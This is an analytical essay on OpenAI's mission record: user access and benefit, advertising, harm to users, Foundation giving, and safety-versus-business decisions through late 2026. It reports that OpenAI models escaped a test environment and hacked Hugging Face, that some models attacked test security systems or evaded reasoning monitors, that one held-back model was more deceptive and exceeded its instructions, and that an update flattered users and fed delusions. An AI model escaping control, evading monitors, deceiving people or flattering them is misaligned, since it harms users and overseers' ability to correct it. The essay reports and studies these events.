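Free users get less than subscribers. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, free users could send it ten messages every five hours before ChatGPT moved them to a smaller model. Subscribers paying $20 a month had much higher limits, and those paying $200 had almost unlimited use and a stronger version. OpenAI often changes these limits, but the gap could widen because an AI agent that works on a task for hours costs the company far more than a short answer. If agents become the most valuable form of AI,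 a free chatbot will give people a shrinking share of what the technology can do. The free version already falls well short of Altman and Pachocki's goal of making AI available to everyone "to use as much as they need".

ChatGPT use has spread quickly in poorer countries. OpenAI said that by May 2025 it was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones, though from a much lower base. The company launched a cheaper subscription in India in August 2025 for 399 rupees a month (less than $5), and later offered it free there for a year. But about 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025, according to the International Telecommunication Union, and OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced projects on voice AI and on forecasts for smallholder farmers, which might help people who can't easily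 use a typed chatbot.

OpenAI's policy agenda also says that its users include as many women as men, and more people earning under $100,000 than over. The company says this mirrors the global workforce. The balance between men and women is an achievement, because most early users were men. The income figure shows little, since most people earn less than $100,000 even in the United States. A product used mainly by the richest tenth of the world's population could easily have more users below that income than above it.

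### What people do with it

The best evidence on use comes from *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by Aaron Chatterji, then OpenAI's chief economist, and six co-authors, including the Harvard economist David Deming. They had AI models sort about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 by topic and purpose so no researcher had to read them. The sample covered the free and paid consumer versions but left out business accounts, users who said they were under 18, and people who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages.

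Nearly 80% of the conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing. About a tenth of all messages asked for tutoring or teaching, while 4.2% were about computer programming and 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year. Adults under 26 sent nearly half of all the messages from users whose age was known.

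These findings support OpenAI's picture of an ordinary, useful tool more than the picture of a toy or an artificial companion. They don't show whether users ended up better off. A student who asks for an explanation and a student who asks for a finished essay might both count as getting help with writing or study, but only the first is likely to learn much.

An experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, published in *Science* in 2023, is more direct evidence of benefit. They gave 453 professionals writing tasks and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time, and graders rated their work about 18% higher. Weaker writers gained the most. But the tasks took less than an hour, so the experiment couldn't show what happens to writers' pay or skills when everyone has the tool.

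The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson have tried to measure the benefit to users in dollars. They asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to go without generative AI for a month, and the average answer was $98. Across about 82 million adult users, that adds up to roughly $97 billion for all of 2024. OpenAI's worldwide revenue that year was $3.7 billion, so users seem to have kept far more of the value than the company did.

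The estimate covers every company's AI tools. If ChatGPT alone had disappeared, most of its users could have switched to a competitor, so OpenAI's own contribution was smaller. The estimate also leaves out people who lost work to AI or received large amounts of machine-written spam. Even after a large reduction for these problems, OpenAI's claim that it benefits a great many people is sound.

### Would any popular product qualify?

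One objection is that any large consumer company could say the same. In 2019 Brynjolfsson, Collis and Felix Eggers estimated that the typical American would need about $17,500 a year to give up search engines, roughly 15 times the yearly figure for generative AI. The ratio is very rough because the surveys used different methods. Still, Google has provided free search to billions of people for decades, and it isn't generally considered a charity.

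The objection is particularly awkward for OpenAI because its founders set it up to stop a company like Google from controlling AGI. If a free and useful product were enough to fulfil the mission, Google could have fulfilled it by building AGI first and giving everyone a chatbot.

OpenAI has two decent replies. The first is that ChatGPT probably gave people free access sooner than they would otherwise have had it, since Google had a capable chatbot in 2021 but kept it from the public. The second is that a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI and owns a large part of it, which is not true of Google. The first reply becomes weaker each year because competitors now offer free chatbots too, so the distinctive part of OpenAI's case increasingly depends on what the Foundation does with its money and control.

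### Advertising

In May 2024 Altman called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described ads as a last resort. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing them in the United States on the free version and the cheapest subscription. It promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that it would not show ads to minors or next to sensitive topics such as mental health. It also said it doesn't design ChatGPT to maximise the time people spend on it.

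Advertising can serve the mission by paying for access for people who can't afford a subscription. It also gives OpenAI a reason to keep free users talking and to learn what they might buy. Zoë Hitzig, a co-author of the study of ChatGPT use, resigned from OpenAI that month and explained why in The New York Times. She accepted that ads could be a legitimate source of income. But people had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs because they thought it had no other agenda, she wrote, and she worried that a company under pressure to sell ads could use this record to manipulate them. OpenAI's promises address this worry, but outsiders can't easily check whether the company keeps them.

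### Harm to users

At ChatGPT's scale, rare problems affect many people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress. Many of these people would have been unwell anyway, and some may have found the conversation helpful.

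Several families say ChatGPT has caused harm. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, over other suicides and severe delusions. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026) notes that Florida's attorney general has also gone to court over whether OpenAI adequately protects minors. OpenAI denies that it caused Raine's death and says ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to seek help. It has since added parental controls, and its policy agenda supports compulsory age checks and independent audits.

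Research on less severe harm is inconclusive. In a 2025 trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed nearly 1,000 people for four weeks and found that those who chose to use ChatGPT more each day reported more loneliness and dependence. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have used it more.

None of this comes close to showing that ChatGPT does more harm than good overall. But an overall benefit can still leave some people worse off, and OpenAI's mission refers to all of humanity. People who never use ChatGPT can also bear costs. In *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, Beaty (2026) mentions communities that fear data centres will raise their electricity bills. OpenAI says it will pay its own way on energy.

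### What the Foundation gives

OpenAI's nonprofit gave away very little until recently. According to Beaty, its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when the work moved to the for-profit company, and it granted $7.6 million in 2024. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Foundation committed $25 billion, with no deadline, to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for helping society cope with the risks of AI. In March 2026, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, some of it towards the $25 billion.

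It has announced several large programmes since:

- **Alzheimer's disease.** In April the Foundation was finalising more than $100 million for six research institutions to generate data and help design drugs, according to Trefethen, in *AI for Alzheimer’s*.
- **Scientific data.** In September it announced more than $125 million for open datasets, such as one on how the body absorbs potential drugs (Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*).
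- **Community groups.** OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 American nonprofits that will share $50 million. A similar fund gave $40.5 million to 208 groups in December 2025.

The Foundation also plans to fund protection against biological threats, independent tests of AI models, research on how AI affects children, and help for workers.

The open datasets are probably the clearest public good on this list. Mahajan and Trefethen argue that some valuable datasets never get created because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. Once an open dataset exists, researchers anywhere can use it, including those at OpenAI's competitors.

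### Is it giving enough?

The Foundation's shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. According to the New York Times report that Slashdot quotes, this makes it the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. It gave about $41 million to over 200 organisations in 2025. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (4 December 2026) adds that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million of it.

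| | Amount | Share of the $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Grants in 2025 | $41 million | 0.025% |
| Grants approved in the eight months to December 2026 | $1 billion | 0.6% |
| 5% of assets, the usual yearly minimum for a private foundation | $8.35 billion | 5% |
| The commitment of October 2025, with no deadline | $25 billion | 15% |

Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called the OpenAI Foundation's first round of grants "embarrassingly small", according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). But comparing the grants with the OpenAI Foundation's assets is harsh, because it acquired its shares only on 28 October 2025 and can't easily sell them while OpenAI isn't listed on a stock market. A foundation with almost no staff would also probably waste much of the money if it hurried to spend billions.

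The 5% rule doesn't bind the Foundation either, because it is legally a public charity. Some commentators thought the restructuring had turned it into a private foundation, but Aprill argues in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that it still qualifies as a public charity. The usual reason for exempting public charities is that they depend on continuing support from the public, which can stop giving if they hoard money. That reason hardly applies to OpenAI's nonprofit, which received $4,433 in contributions in 2024, though the exemption may still be legally correct.

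Even if the rule did apply, the Foundation would not be far behind yet. The rule counts an asset in proportion to the part of the year a foundation held it, and gives the foundation until the end of the following year to spend the money. The Foundation held its stake for about 64 days of 2025, so on a simple calculation (5% × $167 billion × 64/365) it would have to spend about $1.5 billion by the end of 2026. It has approved about two-thirds of that and paid out less. For 2026, a full year, it would have to spend more than $8 billion by the end of 2027, even if its shares had not risen in value, so the next year is a much better test of its generosity than the last one.

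The comparison with the Novo Nordisk Foundation is also fairly favorable to OpenAI. That foundation is far older and also depends heavily on one company. It awarded about $1.5 billion in 2024, the same annual rate as OpenAI's approval of $1 billion in eight months.

The difficulty of selling shares explains only part of the delay. OpenAI's current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors in October 2025, so private sales of that size are possible. But if the Foundation sold shares now, it might compete for buyers with the company, which is still trying to raise $20 billion. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they have a reason to wait. Waiting has paid off so far, because the company's valuation has more than doubled since the restructuring.

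Not For Private Gain has a better argument for urgency, which is that OpenAI's leaders expect AGI very soon. It cites an interview in which Altman said he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, preparations for AGI are worth most now. At $1 billion a year, the OpenAI Foundation would need 25 years to honour its $25 billion commitment. In August 2026 it described its team as "still small" and advertised more than 20 jobs, so it seems to be preparing to give faster.

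### A charity or a corporate giving programme?

Catherine Bracy, whose organisation TechEquity belongs to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that the Foundation was "a glorified corporate social responsibility program", however much it spent. On this view, the Foundation funds causes that make the company look good and avoids those that might restrain it.

Not For Private Gain gives the example of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. The OpenAI Foundation became a founding partner in June 2026. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft seemed to be contributing from their businesses, whereas OpenAI contributed through the Foundation. If the company would otherwise have paid, the Foundation saved it money. The Foundation's staff also have close ties to the company. Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the work on AI resilience, co-founded OpenAI, and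 Anna Makanju, who works with other nonprofits, was one of its vice-presidents.

The terms of the community grants count against Bracy's view, since the groups may spend the money as they like and need not use OpenAI's products. PICO California, a network of faith and community groups, received $450,000 although it belongs to the same coalition as Bracy's organisation and planned to keep campaigning. A company that wanted to buy silence would have chosen a different recipient. OpenAI treated other critics less generously. During the Musk lawsuit, it subpoenaed several nonprofits, including members of the coalition, for their internal communications and information about any ties to Musk. It had a legal reason to look for such ties, but small organisations could reasonably find the demands intimidating.

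The Foundation's dependence on the share price is a more basic problem than its choice of grants. At the end of 2025, a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would have cost the Foundation about $17 billion, or 17 times what it has approved since April. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) appeared alongside a report that the company's annualised revenue had not grown for two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition wants the Foundation to diversify. Taylor has presented the dependence as an advantage because the Foundation gains when the company succeeds. That has been true so far, but money to protect people from AI could also run short just when the company is in trouble and most tempted to cut corners.

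### A share in wealth and decisions

At today's valuations, the Foundation could not give everyone a meaningful share of AI's wealth. If it sold its whole stake for $167 billion and divided the money among the world's 8.2 billion people, each would get about $20. The Foundation can do more good by funding science than by handing out the money, but the small amount per person shows how far OpenAI is from making humanity rich.

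OpenAI replies that a company can't solve this problem alone. Altman's 2026 principles say governments may need new economic models so that everyone can share in the gains, and OpenAI's policy agenda mentions public wealth funds, tax reform and stronger safety nets. This division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves the promise of shared prosperity to governments, most of which have no power to tax OpenAI's profits. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has proposed that AI companies give the US government a 5% stake, but that stake would belong to only one country. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI has not made clear whether its own contribution would come from new shares or from existing holdings such as the Foundation's.

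The public has even less of a share in decisions. Altman wants "democratic processes", not labs alone, to settle the most important choices about AI. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to help set rules for AI. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people in various countries how its models should behave, and changed some of its written rules in response. OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt.

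In 2025, OpenAI also convened a commission on its nonprofit's future, and the commission held forums across California. In its report, *Toward a People-First Future in The Age of Intelligence*, Huerta, Lozano and colleagues (2025) thanked the many people who will face AI's dangers "without guarantee of ownership in its promises". They recommended much more money for the nonprofit, more openness and wide consultation with communities. OpenAI called their work "valuable input", and the community fund was one result. But the advice was not binding, and the commission disbanded after it reported.

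Users who dislike OpenAI's choices can switch to another chatbot, which gives them some influence over prices and features but does nothing for someone whose job disappears because an employer bought AI. OpenAI can argue that elected governments already represent the public, but governments have so far left most decisions about AI to the companies. Without waiting for a law, the Foundation's board could let users, workers or grant recipients choose some of its members, much as the farmers who joined electricity cooperatives elected the people who ran them.

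## What has OpenAI chosen when safety and business conflicted?

OpenAI has a mixed record of accepting losses for its mission. In 2023 and 2024, it failed to deliver the computing power it had promised for safety research and rushed at least one launch. In 2026, it paused some training and held back a new model shortly before its planned release, two of the clearest sacrifices in its history. But these decisions delayed OpenAI by weeks, and it does not seem to have suffered a lasting disadvantage against its competitors.

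### A fifth of the compute

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised it 20% of the compute the company had already secured.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it did not cover compute that OpenAI secured later. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, the team's share would fall to about 2% after two years and less than 1% after three.

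Even so, the team doesn't seem to have received it. In May 2024 half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI had never come close to providing the 20%, and that its leaders had repeatedly turned down requests for more processors. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

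OpenAI said it was moving the work into its other research teams. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do". That August, he wrote that OpenAI had committed the previous July to spending at least 20% of its computing resources on "safety efforts across the entire company". This was a different promise, because company-wide safety efforts could include the filters and tests that ChatGPT needs anyway as a commercial product, whereas the Superalignment team was preparing for systems that did not exist yet. OpenAI has not published figures showing whether it kept either promise.

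This is probably the best evidence of drift that critics cite. The promise was public and specific, and OpenAI has never said that keeping it became impossible. The company spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, so it was not short of resources.

### Safety teams that closed

OpenAI has since closed other teams whose work concerned safety or the mission.

| Team | Task | Closed | OpenAI's explanation or next step |
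|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI more capable than people | May 2024 | Moved the work into other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Judging whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI | October 2024 | Spread its members across other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Explaining the mission to staff and the public | February 2026 | Called it a routine reorganisation |
| Preparedness | Tracking catastrophic risks from new models | August 2026 | Reportedly gave its duties to other groups |

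Miles Brundage announced the end of the AGI Readiness team when he resigned as its leader, and OpenAI confirmed the end of the Mission Alignment team to TechCrunch. The evidence on Preparedness is weaker because it comes from an AI-generated summary of news coverage, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

A company can close a team and still continue the team's work. Safety specialists who work alongside the people building a model may even have more influence than a separate group. But a separate group can have its own budget and a leader who argues for it, and the Superalignment team struggled to get compute even with those advantages.

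The departures of 2024 are more worrying than the reorganisations. The Decoder reported that at least seven people working on AGI safety left between November 2023 and May 2024, including two whom OpenAI dismissed for alleged leaks. By August around half of the safety-focused staff had gone. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune (2024) that he suspected many had left because they thought, as he did, that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about the risks. People who resign are more likely to think badly of a company than those who stay, but these people had joined OpenAI to work on safety, and a large share of them left.

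### Months of testing, then days

OpenAI's defenders can point to launches it delayed. In 2019 it published GPT-2 in four stages between February and November, starting with the smallest version, and reported no strong evidence of misuse. Other researchers criticised the delay, but it cost OpenAI little money because the company had no product to sell.

OpenAI made a larger commercial sacrifice with GPT-4. It finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after more than six months of testing and adjustment that involved over 50 outside experts. In the meantime, it launched ChatGPT with an older, much weaker model. But its partner Microsoft later told The New York Times that it had tried an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its search engine before the two companies' joint safety board had reviewed the test.

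Testing became much quicker after ChatGPT's success. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had cut the safety tests of GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, to about a week to meet its May launch date. One person told the newspaper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but said it "didn't cut corners". In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups often had only days to test new models, and that testers had found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Automation plausibly speeds up routine checks, but it can't easily replace months of people trying out unexpected uses.

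OpenAI has admitted that it made "the wrong call" in April 2025 when it launched an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Some of its expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in a trial liked the update. ChatGPT then praised foolish plans and encouraged some users' delusions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the launch. This was a small but clear conflict between safety and growth, because OpenAI gave more weight to evidence that customers liked the model than to its experts' doubts.

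### If a competitor takes more risk

The *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI revised in April 2025, contains the company's rules for dangerous models. If a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also do so during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

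The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. Critics saw this as permission to join a race to the bottom, but the conditions are fairly strict. OpenAI must confirm that the competitor has released such a model, announce the change publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

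The clause makes commercial sense because a careful lab could lose customers to a careless one. It can also reasonably be defended on safety grounds, since strict safeguards on one model protect people less when a similar model is available without them. Anthropic adopted a comparable exception in 2024. The weakness is that OpenAI itself judges whether it has met most of the conditions. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI has never used the clause, so it is evidence only of what the company might sacrifice under pressure.

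### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed the following Tuesday that its models were responsible, as TechCentral.ie reported.

The news brought new calls for legal curbs on AI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026). On 24 July, Forlini's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that other AI executives wanted far more detail about what had happened. Nearly four weeks later, OpenAI still had not said publicly what it had asked the models to do or whether it had known that they were attacking other companies. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published a detailed report in late August after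 OpenAI brought it in to investigate. OpenAI had noticed signs of trouble well before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, California's attorney general also began looking into the incident.

Before its models attacked another company, OpenAI had chosen not to monitor every model that could use tools. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it acknowledged this gap and said it had concentrated on the training and internal uses it considered riskiest. Its new system covers more of this work, and OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it monitors. OpenAI had therefore been saving money by forgoing wider monitoring, a precaution that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called "101 of agent monitoring". Nobody at OpenAI chose profit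 over safety by letting the attack happen, and the company probably misjudged the risk rather than knowingly accepting it. Outsiders would not have heard of the gap without the break-in.

### The pause in August 2026

OpenAI gave up more in its response. In its research clusters, it immediately stopped running frontier models that could execute code or reach the internet, and it checked each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

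A separate problem added to the delay. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. At that level, a model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI later concluded that Astra could do this. The company had already put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

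*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused AI development over safety. Altman wrote that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety work. Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, did not join the pause. Days earlier it had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

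OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but it did not publish a total. Experts told Forlini that the computing needed to investigate the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At its 2026 rate, OpenAI spends $15 million on compute in less than three hours. The lost research time must have been worth much more, but the delay was short. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had restarted the large run on 28 August, though it was still holding back some smaller experiments. On 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown, it launched the model as GPT-6 Astra, at first for a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

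The pause was also not entirely voluntary. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for a Critical model during development, and another break-in would have been disastrous for a company under investigation. In June the US government had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). OpenAI still met the test, because it kept an inconvenient promise.

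It is harder to say whether OpenAI released Astra too soon. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests when OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor. OpenAI watches for bad behaviour partly by reading a model's written reasoning. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there, and could sometimes evade the monitors in adversarial tests. Its test results are encouraging, but OpenAI released it while one of the company's main ways of catching mistakes was becoming less reliable.

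### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. The company expected it to be much better at completing tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), which recounts the Wall Street Journal's reporting. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had scored poorly on alignment tests, was more prone to deception than earlier models, and was more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task.

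This is the best case that OpenAI's defenders cite. OpenAI had apparently made the decision by itself, and the model's persistence was valuable to customers as well as dangerous. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI with taking its duty to limit harm seriously, but argued that a private company shouldn't decide whether the public gets such a product. The framework would also have allowed OpenAI's leadership to reject the delay it accepted.

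The commercial loss was probably modest. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI had released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before. OpenAI had released a further version of Astra by 21 November, when *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the safety documentation, so customers waited several weeks for an upgrade. They would also have had reason to dislike GPT-6.1, since few businesses want an assistant that deceives them or opens accounts without permission.

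OpenAI may also have been thinking about Washington. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) noted that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The timing could be a coincidence, because the Wall Street Journal published the news first. A political motive also wouldn't explain the poor test results.

On the same day, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document a model's safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally they would produce safety cases, the structured arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star", so it did not promise to meet that standard yet.

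In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, and said the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases. That may be true, but OpenAI released several new models between September and November. Outsiders can't see how many it would have released under its old rules, so they can't measure how much the new rules have slowed releases.

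### Three dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had "parted ways" with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a breach of trust. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) includes both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the group it had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that advanced models can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.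 He believes OpenAI dismissed all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule, and OpenAI may enforce that rule more strictly when the information is embarrassing. A company with dangerous technology needs to control what information gets out. But an outside investigation is useful only if staff can speak frankly to the investigators, and a dismissal over contact with METR could discourage others from doing so even if it was justified. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports that the three raised this concern in their letter.

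OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* could not establish what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. Two such disputes do not prove that OpenAI punishes dissent, because safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most staff do and so have more chances to break the rules. OpenAI could address the suspicion by letting an independent reviewer examine the 2026 evidence and publish the conclusions.

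### How the public finds out

Any list of OpenAI's choices leaves out the ones nobody reported, so it helps to look at how each case became public.

| Case | What OpenAI did | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Delayed the full model by nine months | OpenAI |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Tested it for more than six months | OpenAI |
| Superalignment, 2023–24 | Reportedly withheld promised compute | People familiar with the team |
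| GPT-4o, 2024 | Reportedly squeezed tests into about a week | Employees |
| Flattering update, 2025 | Released it despite testers' doubts | OpenAI, after users complained |
| Two models, dates unknown | Delayed them at the safety committee's request | Zico Kolter, in court |
| Limited monitoring, before July 2026 | Left some models unwatched | OpenAI, after the break-in |
| Training pause, August 2026 | Stopped some training for two weeks | OpenAI |
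| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Held it back | The Wall Street Journal, then OpenAI |

OpenAI announced most of its sacrifices itself, but its compromises usually became public through staff or after something had gone wrong. There are probably others that remain unknown. Until 2024, staff who left OpenAI could lose the shares they had earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which gave them a strong reason to keep quiet. After Vox revealed this, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the terms, and OpenAI dropped them.

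The bias can also make OpenAI look worse. The two delays that Kolter described became public because Musk sued, and OpenAI had not publicized them. A company may prefer not to mention a delayed model because doing so would tell competitors and investors that it is behind schedule. There may be other undisclosed delays that would improve OpenAI's record.

OpenAI's choices also seem to have changed over time. Most of the known safety compromises happened between 2023 and 2025, when the company was growing fast and its models could do limited harm. The largest business sacrifices came after July 2026. OpenAI's leaders can say they always planned to become more careful as the models became more dangerous, which is roughly what they had promised. A less generous explanation is that safety and business came to conflict less, because once OpenAI's models had broken into another company, releasing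 an unreliable model threatened the stock-market listing as well as the public.

Both explanations fit the pause and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. A better test would be a safeguard that required a large sacrifice from OpenAI and protected people who were not its customers and could not damage its reputation. The Superalignment promise came close, because it would have diverted scarce processors from products to a problem that few customers had noticed. OpenAI has made no comparable sacrifice since, and none of its delays has required it to let a competitor stay ahead for long, as the stop-and-assist clause might.
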